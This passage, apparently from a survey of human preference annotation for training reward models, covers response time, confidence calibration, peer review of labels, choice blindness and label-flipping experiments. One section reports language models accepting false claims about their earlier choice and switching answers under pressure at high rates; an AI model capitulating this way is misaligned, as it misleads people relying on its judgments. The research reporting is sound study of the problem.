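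The table compares two answers from the same person. Different annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on instructions and 72% on musical quality, with alphas of 0.38 and 0.45. It would be more useful to test the confidence scores on the 492 pairs that received more than one vote. Researchers could check whether high-confidence votes match a second person's vote more often than low-confidence ones.

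### Response time

A program can record how long annotators take without asking them anything. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people chose faster when their preference was stronger. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a marker starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer. The marker moves about at random while the difference in value between the answers pulls it steadily towards the better answer's boundary. The person chooses the answer whose boundary the marker reaches first, and the response time is how long it takes to get there.

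*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at −½ and ½. The chance of choosing the better answer then follows the Bradley–Terry formula. On average, the marker ends up at a position equal to the pull multiplied by the time, which gives:

difference in value = (chance of choosing the better answer − ½) / average time

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
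|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.062 |

When the difference grows from 4 to 8, fewer than two choices in a hundred change, so the increase is hard to detect from labels alone. But the average time taken to choose falls by half. In theory, then, timing helps most where nearly everyone makes the same choice.

In practice, response time can be a very weak signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in MultiPref, using agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in for strength. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.05, or −0.08 when they compared each annotator's times only with one another. Time correlated much more strongly with the length of the text, at 0.47. Using agreement in training improved their reward models, but using response time did not.

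One likely reason is that the response time included the time annotators spent grading their preference, rating other qualities and writing a justification. Someone with a strong preference and a lot to write would look hesitant. A designer who wants both a written reason and a response time could record when the annotator chooses, before the text box opens. Reading time would still be a problem, since annotators spend most of a long comparison reading.

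de Langis and colleagues therefore tracked the reading itself. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over it to read, and had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs. Annotators who disagreed had read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Rereading in general was more common among annotators who agreed, perhaps because it often served as a final check. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned last to the answer they chose.

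Rereading a text can therefore indicate either doubt or care. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, which fits poorly with their result. A 7% difference in average reading speed is also far too small to show which individual labels are doubtful.

Annotators can also be quite sure of a choice without reading both answers to the end, and so miss an error in the last line, such as a wrong dose. The mouse data showed that they skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected.

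### Checking confidence against known answers

Where correct answers exist, researchers can check directly whether 70% means 70%. They mix pairs with known answers, such as doses from a leaflet, into the normal work. They then group an annotator's labels by stated confidence and compare each group with the share that was right. For an invented annotator, the result might be:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Actual rate |
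|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

This annotator's confidence ratings are useful because the labels with higher ratings are right more often, but the 80% and 95% ratings are each ten percentage points too high. A developer can correct for this by treating them as 70% and 85%.

Each group of labels given at the same confidence has to be large. A perfectly calibrated annotator who gives ten labels at 70% may easily get five or nine of them right. With 100 labels, the annotator will usually get between 61 and 79 right. If one pair in ten has a known answer, the annotator has to label about 1,000 pairs at 70% to produce 100 labels that can be checked. Researchers can reach that number sooner by combining several annotators, but one person's overconfidence may then cancel out another's caution.

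The Brier score summarizes the comparison as an average penalty per label, so lower is better. If *p* is the stated confidence as a fraction, the penalty is (1 − p)² for a correct label and p² for a wrong one. The annotator in the table scores 0.183. Someone who gave the same labels but always stated 75.5% confidence, the overall share that was right, would score 0.185. The annotator's overconfidence therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of telling safer labels from riskier ones. After the correction, the score improves to 0.175.

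The Brier score also gives annotators a reason to be honest. Suppose an annotator believes that a label is 70% likely to be right:

- Reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.
- Reporting 1 costs 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 on average.

If the annotator believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The annotator controls only the second term, which is zero when the report matches the belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting one's true belief minimizes the expected penalty.

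A simpler penalty can encourage annotators to exaggerate their confidence. If the penalty were 1 − p for a correct label and p for a wrong one, where p is the reported confidence, an annotator with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The Brier score penalizes large exaggerations much more than small ones. An annotator who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 loses only 0.01 on average, so if pay varies only slightly with the score, choosing an exact figure may not be worth the effort.

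All of this requires an answer key, such as a leaflet that gives the right dose, and there is no such key for which of two poems is better. A researcher could use the majority vote as the key, but annotators would then do best to report how likely the majority was to agree with them, even if their confidence in their own judgment was different. Peer prediction is an attempt to do without a key by paying annotators based on how their reports compare with one another. Strength of preference is harder to check even where a key exists, because the leaflet shows which dose is right but not how much better the right dose makes an answer.

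## Having annotators review one another

Another annotator can judge whether an annotator's reason makes sense, even when there is no answer key. Projects organise this review in four main ways.

| Design | What reviewers do | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | Discuss each disagreement until they settle on one label | The question has one right answer | Hides valid disagreement |
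| Independent validation | Accept or reject every label and its reason, without conferring | More than one label may be valid | Adds a second round of work |
| Expert review with revision | Point out faults for someone to correct | Test questions and rubric items | Needs scarce experts |
| Community ranking | Put several answers in order | A project has many volunteers and little money | Gives an order without reasons |

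In adjudication, annotators first label alone and then discuss the items on which they differ. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, a study of how useful peer reviewers' comments are to a scientific paper's authors. Two of the researchers scored a set of comments independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed on one score for each. They needed single scores to test candidate annotators against, and they hired the two candidates who came closest. But the final scores don't show how far apart the researchers had been or who gave way. Hiring the people who agree most with the researchers also makes later agreement look better than it would be among other readers.

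### Expert review with revision

The writer of a test question can repair it after review, so the reviewer has more options than accepting or rejecting it. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, specialists checked each question together with its answer and explanation. The writer and the reviewer had to agree on the question or discard it. Short-answer questions went through at least one independent review. Open-ended research questions went through at least two, partly because they are graded with rubrics, which the researchers consider less precise. Discarding disputed questions suits an exam, but in a preference dataset it would remove valid disagreement, as it did in CW-Atomic.

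Experts can review rubric items in the same way. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed a pool of 32,274 items and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight items. The benchmark's creators then adapted the tasks and rubrics further, and they acknowledge that no new human review followed. A merged or reworded item can therefore mean something the experts never approved.

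Revision also leaves some faults behind. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult questions, audited a sample of 200, removed or revised questions with faults like those it found, and then audited a new sample of 200. It estimates that experts still disagree on 15.4% of the published questions. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 10% to 20%.

### Community ranking in OpenAssistant

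OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, had volunteers review one another's messages on a much larger scale. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, rated messages for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies to the same message. The platform removed a message when several people marked it as spam, and human moderators examined the other breaches.

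The researchers merged conflicting rankings with a variant of a voting method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. The standard method compares replies two at a time. Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Seven of the nine prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. The method accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any that would complete a cycle. Here it ignores the majority for C over A and ranks the replies A, B, C. The final order doesn't show that five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A.

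Volunteers also earned points, and many of the points for a reply depended on how others later ranked it. This encourages care, but it also encourages volunteers to write what others already like. Any scheme that rewards annotators by comparing them with their peers has this problem.

The data represents a narrower group than the number of volunteers suggests. A small number of very active users contributed much of it, and the volunteers who answered a survey were 89.1% men, with a median age of 26. Reinforcement learning on the rankings improved the project's chatbots on some benchmarks but not others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a chatbot.

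### VariErr: judging every label and its reason

A ranking or a settled label can't show whether an annotator in the minority made a mistake or had a valid reason. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-round procedure for telling these apart. The task is natural language inference, in which annotators read one sentence, the premise, and decide whether, given the premise, a second sentence must be true (Entailment), must be false (Contradiction) or could be either (Neutral).

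In round one, four annotators labelled the same 500 items. Three were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was one of the researchers. They could choose more than one label for an item, but had to explain each label in a sentence. This produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". That gave 7,732 judgments, four for each reason.

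The researchers define the outcomes as follows:

- A reason is self-validated if its author accepts it in round two.
- A reason is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.
- A label is an error if none of the reasons for it is self-validated.

According to the premise of one item, a newspaper's price for preprints could be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

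| Label | Reason | Author accepts it later? | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise doesn't give a maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | 2 of 3 |

Entailment and Contradiction are both errors here, because the annotators who gave them later withdrew them. But peers validated the reason for Contradiction, so a project that relied on peers would keep that label. The annotator was probably right to withdraw it, since "as low as" sets no upper limit. So relying on a majority of peers can preserve a bad reason as well as remove a good one.

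Another item shows why the researchers judge reasons separately from labels. The premise is that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the second sentence claims that they helped to convert them. All four annotators chose Contradiction. In round two, one of them was no longer sure of their reason, which mentioned only territory and left out conversion. The label was kept because the other three annotators stood by their reasons. One annotator had also chosen Entailment, with a reason about a speaker who "does not understand", and all four annotators rejected that reason.

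### What the second round changed

The two kinds of validation are alternative filters, each applied to the original 1,933 reasons. The table counts each label once per item, no matter how many annotators chose it.

| | Reasons left | Labels left | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated only | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated only | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

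This version of alpha gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap. It starts low partly because the researchers chose items from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. As with the filtered votes in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the rise to 0.69 doesn't prove that the remaining labels are more accurate. Self-validation is a little better in this respect, because annotators judged their own reasons and weren't told to agree with anyone.

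Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of 500 items (37.6%). This can't be the number of errors as they define them, because self-validation removed only 129 labels (878 − 749), so at most 129 items (25.8%) can contain an erroneous label. The 188 probably includes every item on which an annotator did not accept one or more of their own reasons, even if another reason was enough to keep the label.

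Round one took each annotator about 26 hours and round two about 15, so the review added nearly 60% to the work. That comes to about 28 seconds per judgment. A project that can't review every item could send only the disputed ones to a second round, but it would miss mistakes that all the annotators share.

The researchers also tested whether peers' judgments could predict which labels annotators would withdraw. They ranked the 878 labels by how many times peers had accepted the reasons for them, with the least accepted first. Annotators had withdrawn 47 of the first 100 labels, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Ranking the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen each one put 35 withdrawn labels in the first 100. Three trained colleagues who read the reasons did better than 100 people who gave only labels. However, annotators judged their own labels after reading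 the same list of reasons as their peers, which probably brought the two sets of judgments closer together.

### What a majority can wrongly delete

Peers and authors often disagreed about which reasons for the Neutral label to reject. At least one side rejected 153 of these reasons. Peers alone rejected 92, and the paper's totals imply that authors alone rejected 35 and both sides rejected only 26. By contrast, most of the rejected reasons for Entailment and Contradiction were rejected by both sides. The reason given for Neutral is usually that the premise leaves something open, and readers differ in how much they take for granted. Someone who fills the gap with common sense will reject the reason, while its author may still think the premise leaves the question open.

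A panel of three also makes mistakes by chance. If 80% of competent readers would accept a reason, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen peers accept it is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%, so the panel deletes about one such reason in ten. If only 25% of readers would accept it, the panel deletes it 84% of the time, even if those readers understood the text correctly.

The wording of the question gives some protection to labels that reviewers would not choose themselves. VariErr asked annotators whether a reason made sense, which is easier to agree to than whether they would choose the same label. In the newspaper item, two people accepted the reason for Contradiction although neither had chosen that label. A form that asks only whether the reviewer agrees with the label would lose this protection.

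Authors can also misjudge their own reasons. An author may withdraw a sound reason after seeing that three colleagues chose something else, or may stand by an unsound one. In experiments on choice blindness, people defended choices they had never made.

It is safer to delete a label only when both the annotators who gave it and their peers reject every reason for it. If they disagree, the designer can keep the label, record the votes and ask someone new, ideally with better evidence, such as the leaflet in the painkiller example.

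### Stable habits

Peer review is especially likely to remove the views of an annotator who consistently reads the task differently from the others. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such consistent differences in VariErr. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator used Neutral more often and Entailment less often than anyone else, while another used Contradiction the most. The annotators' explanations also differed in length and in how often they contained words such as "may" or "I".

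The researchers then trained a program to identify the annotator from a label and its explanation. They used half of the items for training and the other half for testing, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising what people had written about particular sentences. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, against 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when it combined 50 annotations by the same person. A single annotation was less reliable because an explanation mostly reflects what the sentences are about.

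An annotator who habitually chooses Neutral, for example, may keep being outvoted, and their way of reading can then disappear from the data. But a consistent habit can also come from misunderstanding the instructions. To tell a valid reading from a misunderstanding, a designer can collect the reasons that an annotator's peers repeatedly reject and check whether those reasons follow from the instructions.

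Recognisable habits also weaken anonymity, because an annotator who has read hundreds of explanations may begin to recognise a colleague's style, or their own. The program's success doesn't prove that people can do this, because it received each person's annotations as a group, while VariErr's annotators saw everyone's mixed together.

### Having language models do the review

VariErr also had GPT-4 read the annotators' reasons and estimate the probability that each made sense. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 rated lowest, 46 were errors, almost the same number as for the human peers. The peers did clearly better over the whole ranking, with an average precision of 46.5% against GPT-4's 31.3%. Average precision is high when errors rank ahead of correct labels throughout the list.

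In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four open language models write the reasons as well. Each model explained every label it could justify and scored its own explanations from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. This automates self-validation, but the researchers leave peer validation, in which one model would judge another's reasons, to future work.

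The models were poor at identifying labels that had no justification. Three of the four explained all three labels for every item, while the human annotators had used 1.76 labels per item on average. The models also approved nearly every explanation when they saw one at a time. The smallest Llama model gave an average score of 0.80 this way, but only 0.50 when it saw all its explanations for an item together. Human reviewers may also judge more strictly when they can compare competing reasons, as they could in VariErr.

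The researchers tested whether removing errors helps by training small language models on the labels and having them predict how ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had divided on other items. The table shows the results for a model called BERT. Distance is zero if the predicted shares match the real ones, and F1 measures accuracy, with higher scores being better.

| Training labels | Distance | F1 |
|---|---|---|
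| All human labels | 0.170 | 0.584 |
| Human labels, without the errors that annotators identified | 0.251 | 0.550 |
| Human labels, without the errors that Llama-70B identified | 0.192 | 0.610 |
| Labels that Llama-70B explained and then accepted | 0.072 | 0.621 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that removing errors found by models works better than removing errors found by people. But removing nothing from the human labels usually gave the best distance. Removing errors found by models made the distance worse in 23 of the paper's 24 comparisons, although it improved F1 in all 24.

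The distance figures also favour data with many labels per item. The researchers gave equal weight to every label on an item, so deleting one of two labels made the item look unanimous in the training data. Before validation, three of the models had justified every label for every item, so all three labels were equally likely for each item in the training data. BERT learned nothing about individual items from this, yet its distance was 0.118, better than with the human labels. The fall in F1 from 0.584 to 0.550 after annotators removed their own errors is more convincing evidence that they had deleted something useful, but it is small.

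### Scholarly peer review as ready-made data

Scientists already review one another's work, and in machine learning much of this happens in public. OpenReview, a website used by conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, stores papers with reviewers' scores, written comments and stated confidence, the authors' replies (called rebuttals) and the final decision. These data, supplied by experts, include nearly every kind of signal in the painkiller record.

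In *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025) propose training and testing language models on OpenReview's peer-review records, to which ICLR alone had contributed more than 36,000 papers by 2025. They hope models could learn to justify a score, follow an argument over several rounds, and challenge a false claim instead of pleasing the user.

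One proposed answer to the objection that reviewers are inconsistent is that models should learn from the disagreement. This works if both reviewers have good grounds for their views. If one of them skimmed the paper, the model learns from a mistake. OpenReview has no equivalent of VariErr's second round, in which annotators reconsider every reason.

Sun and colleagues warn that review quality may fall as conferences recruit less experienced reviewers. They borrow a model from population genetics in which new reviewers imitate earlier reviews. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews are bad. If new reviewers copy at random, 20% of the next round will be bad on average. If they are 25% more likely to copy any given good review than any given bad one, the share falls to 20 / (1.25 × 80 + 20) = 16.7%. In their simulations, acting early works better than acting late, because bad habits are harder to remove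 once they are normal. They chose the model's settings for illustration, so the simulations don't measure how fast real reviews are getting worse.

The records also need cleaning before anyone can train on them. Many older collections pair reviews with the revised paper. If a reviewer complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the complaint looks false. *Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the last version of each paper from before the submission deadline. It contains 19,926 papers, 70,668 reviews and 53,818 rebuttals and discussions, along with confidence ratings and changes of score after the rebuttal.

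A change of score may serve as validation, since a reviewer who raises a score has presumably accepted some of the authors' reply. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had to remove messages in which authors only reminded a silent reviewer to respond, so some reviewers may never have considered the reply.

Training on this collection improved predictions of reviewers' scores much more than predictions of the final decision. Before training, two general-purpose models accepted every paper in the test, so they were right 60.2% of the time. Afterwards they were right 63.2% and 62.0% of the time. For the better of the two, the average error in predicted scores fell from 1.96 points to 1.14.

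### Judging the reviewers' reasons

Sadallah and colleagues collected judgments of the reviews themselves. They used the reviewers' line breaks and bullet points to split the critical parts of reviews into separate comments, and 94 of the 100 comments they checked were correctly divided. Reviewers who write in lists therefore produce something close to atomic rationales without being asked.

Three annotators scored each of 1,430 comments from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows their agreement as weighted kappa, first for all comments and then only for those to which at least two annotators gave the same score.

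| Quality | What it measures | All comments | At least two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Whether authors can tell what to do | 0.614 | 0.718 |
| Grounding and specificity | Whether the comment identifies the passage and the problem | 0.435 | 0.517 |
| Verifiability | How well the reviewer supports a claim | 0.495 | 0.665 |
| Helpfulness | Overall use to the authors | 0.511 | 0.664 |

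Verifiability here means how well a comment is supported, not whether it is true, so a false objection can score highly if it is well argued. To get enough training data, the researchers had GPT-4o score another 10,000 comments and explain its scores. Because a model wrote those explanations, they can't replace human reasons in an audit.

Reviewers can also improve their reasons after feedback. According to Sadallah and colleagues, ICLR sent automatic feedback to some of its reviewers in 2025. When reviewers revised their comments in response, authors preferred the new version in 89% of cases. Although authors are good judges of whether a comment helps them, they aren't neutral about whether it is right.

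### Reviewers' confidence

ICLR's reviewers state their confidence separately from their score, so researchers can check how the two are related. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal analysed 4,332 reviews of 1,419 papers submitted to ICLR 2019. More confident reviewers gave scores only slightly further from the middle of the scale. The correlation was 0.15, so confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in how extreme the scores were. This fits the distinction between confidence and strength of preference, since a reviewer can be certain that a paper is mediocre.

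The study can't show whether confident reviewers were right more often, because there is no answer key for a paper's quality. The final decision would be a poor substitute, since it depends partly on the same reviews.

The researchers also looked at 775 papers whose scores all fell between 4 and 7, of which the conference had accepted 246. Reviewers had disagreed more about the rejected papers than about the accepted ones, with an average standard deviation of 0.80 against 0.59. When the researchers picked the 246 papers with the highest average scores, 203 matched the conference's choices. When a program picked 246 by how positive the written reviews sounded, only 137 matched. The program measured only tone, and a polite reviewer can describe a fatal flaw in friendly language, so anyone who wants to learn from written reviews has to identify the objections in them.

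### Consent

Reviewers wrote these reports to help a conference choose papers, and most had no reason to expect that anyone would train a language model on them. Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2023), in *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR*, point out that earlier collections from ICLR and NeurIPS lack reviewers' explicit consent and clear licences. In their view, this rules out reuse on legal and ethical grounds, although researchers commonly reuse the reviews.

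They run a donation scheme for ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for major conferences in computational linguistics. Three parties have to agree before a review becomes public:

1. The reviewer signs a licence for the reviews of that cycle. Without a signature, the reviews stay private.
2. A conference accepts the paper, which prevents the release of unpublished ideas.
3. The authors agree to release the submitted draft and its donated reviews.

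Reviewers stay anonymous unless they ask for credit. They donate the text of their reviews along with their scores and stated confidence, and since April 2023 authors have also been able to donate their replies.

Donors can't legally withdraw a review, because the licence is permanent. The organisers promise reasonable efforts in exceptional cases, but they can't recall copies that other researchers have already used. Dycke and colleagues say the purpose is to study peer review, build tools to assist it, and do basic research on language. They don't mention training general-purpose chatbots, so a developer planning to do that should check the licence and consider whether donors would have expected it.

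The scheme also limits the data to reviewers and authors who chose to take part, and to papers that a conference accepted. A model trained on the donated reviews would therefore learn from many objections that authors answered or that the conference accepted the paper despite, but from few that were serious enough to keep a paper out.

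## Finding errors, unstable choices and invented reasons

Even conscientious annotators make mistakes. In the painkiller example, the annotator might write that B's dose looks wrong and then click B by accident. The label would teach a reward model to prefer the dangerous answer, but anyone who read the reason would see the mistake. Other faults are harder to spot and need other checks.

| Fault | How it shows | Check that can catch it |
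|---|---|---|
| Slip | The reason supports the other answer | Compare the reason with the label |
| Inattention | Wrong labels on obvious pairs | Mix in pairs with known answers |
| Reason made up afterwards | It fits an answer the annotator rejected, or any answer at all | Compare the reason with both answers; plant swaps |
| No stable preference | The annotator chooses differently the next time | Repeat pairs, reworded or in reverse order |
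| Text from a chatbot | Long, polished, pasted text | Record pasting and keystrokes |
| Copying a model's suggestion | Labels move towards the model's when annotators can see them | Hide the suggestion from a random share of annotators |

Annotators who cut corners on purpose can leave the same signs, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats that as a problem of incentives.

### Slips and inattention

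A simple program can find the most obvious faults. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of more than 160,000 comparisons. In some pairs one answer was empty, and in others the two answers were identical, which makes the label useless for training.

The researchers also had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair four times. They removed pairs as too vague when its choices split two to two. They kept pairs where it consistently chose the same answer, even if the annotator had chosen the other one. But GPT-4's consistent choices can still be wrong or reflect different values from the annotator's, so when the two disagree, it is better to show the pair to another person than to reverse the label.

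Written reasons make labeling mistakes easier to find. A reviewer who can't see the label reads the reason and guesses which answer it supports. If the guess doesn't match the label, the item goes back to the annotator. If the reason has to open with a verdict, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a program can compare the verdict with the label.

Inattentive annotators can make usable data more expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers but still pay all 41. This raised the cost per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. In a small pilot with local students, the cost was $68.75.

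The usual defence against careless annotation is the attention check, a task with an obvious answer. A single check on a pair of answers is weak evidence of care, because someone clicking at random passes half the time. With ten checks and one mistake allowed, a random clicker passes about 1% of the time, and a careful annotator who gets 2% of such pairs wrong fails about 1.6% of the time. The checks should look like ordinary work. For example, a pair of answers about a painkiller, one of which gives ten times the dose on the packet, tests whether the annotator reads the figures, while an instruction to "click B" tests only whether they read instructions.

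### Defending a choice they had not made

An attentive annotator can still give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Psychologists have studied this through choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice for another option. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

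In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After each of ten of these choices, participants saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer with a letter or show the other one.

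Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by the answer they described:

| Type | Number | Share | What the participant wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | 9% | The swap itself, as in "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recalled | 69 | 34.5% | The answer they had really chosen |
| Accepted | 42 | 21% | The answer on the page, which they had rejected |
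| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" |

In one accepted case, the user asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a project can't identify invented reasons by their length or writing time.

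Only the 42 accepted justifications clearly defend an answer the participant had rejected, so the 91% is not the share of invented reasons. The 69 recalled ones, which make up 62% of the 111 unchallenged justifications that pointed to either answer, fit the participant's real choice and would match the original label if a dataset stored the two together. The generic ones are hard to interpret because Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped trials, and people may write "Good response" just as often about choices they really made.

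Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who did object, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer wasn't their choice, so someone who only criticised the displayed answer counted as not noticing.

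The response pairs may have made swaps easy to miss. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, so many of the choices were probably close. People forget which of two mediocre answers they preferred more easily than they forget which one gave a dangerous dose. Participants didn't rate how strong their preferences were, so the study can't show whether they noticed more swaps when they had a strong preference.

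Normal annotation involves no such deception, and many annotation tools keep both answers on the screen. The swap happened after the choice and didn't change the recorded label, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. The experiment does show that a fluent, specific reason doesn't prove that its writer held the preference it explains. It had 50 participants from one website, so it can't show how often professional annotators explain preferences they don't hold.

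### Language models under the same test

Developers often replace annotators with language models, so Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

The models could refer to their first reply because it was still in the conversation. When that reply gave a verdict without an explanation, four of the fifteen models became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

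In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%. Switching is sometimes reasonable when two answers are close, but at that rate the label mostly reflects the prompt writer's opinion.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

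Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using no data from the 50 participants. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in the HH-RLHF training pairs and trained two small models on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Both models then scored 8,552 test pairs that kept their original labels.

Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the margin but barely changed accuracy. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

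| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that differ from those of the model trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference between margin and accuracy. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Reversing a random fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A still gets the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

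A smaller margin is therefore partly what a good model should produce when its labels are less reliable. The changed verdicts and the model's growing reliance on length are better evidence of harm. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed.

Wu then applied the central idea of the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments to a more practical setting, where a reward model picks the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Picking with a reward model trained on the original labels raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the model trained on the reversed labels gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. However, Wu measured the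 gains with the reward model trained on the original labels, so no person confirmed whether the selected answers were better or worse.

The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts. Reversing the clear pairs left the margin largely intact but still changed 23% of verdicts, slightly more than the 20.4% changed by random reversals, so errors on clear pairs aren't harmless.

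If this holds for larger models, a project with money for some second opinions should spend most of it on close pairs. Wu adds that annotators are also most easily misled on close pairs. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the language models, and Wu called a model's preference "weak" whenever the model had picked the answer that people rejected, without measuring how strongly the model preferred it.

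The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% shouldn't be used as safety limits. HH-RLHF already contained errors, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%, before any labels were reversed. Reward models in commercial use are also often several times larger than Gemma-2-2B. They may tolerate more errors, as Gemma tolerated more than DeBERTa, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Do the choices measure preferences at all?

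Treating a bad label as a reversed good one assumes that the annotator had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have found for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

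| Kind | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
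| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political remark | 63, 85 |

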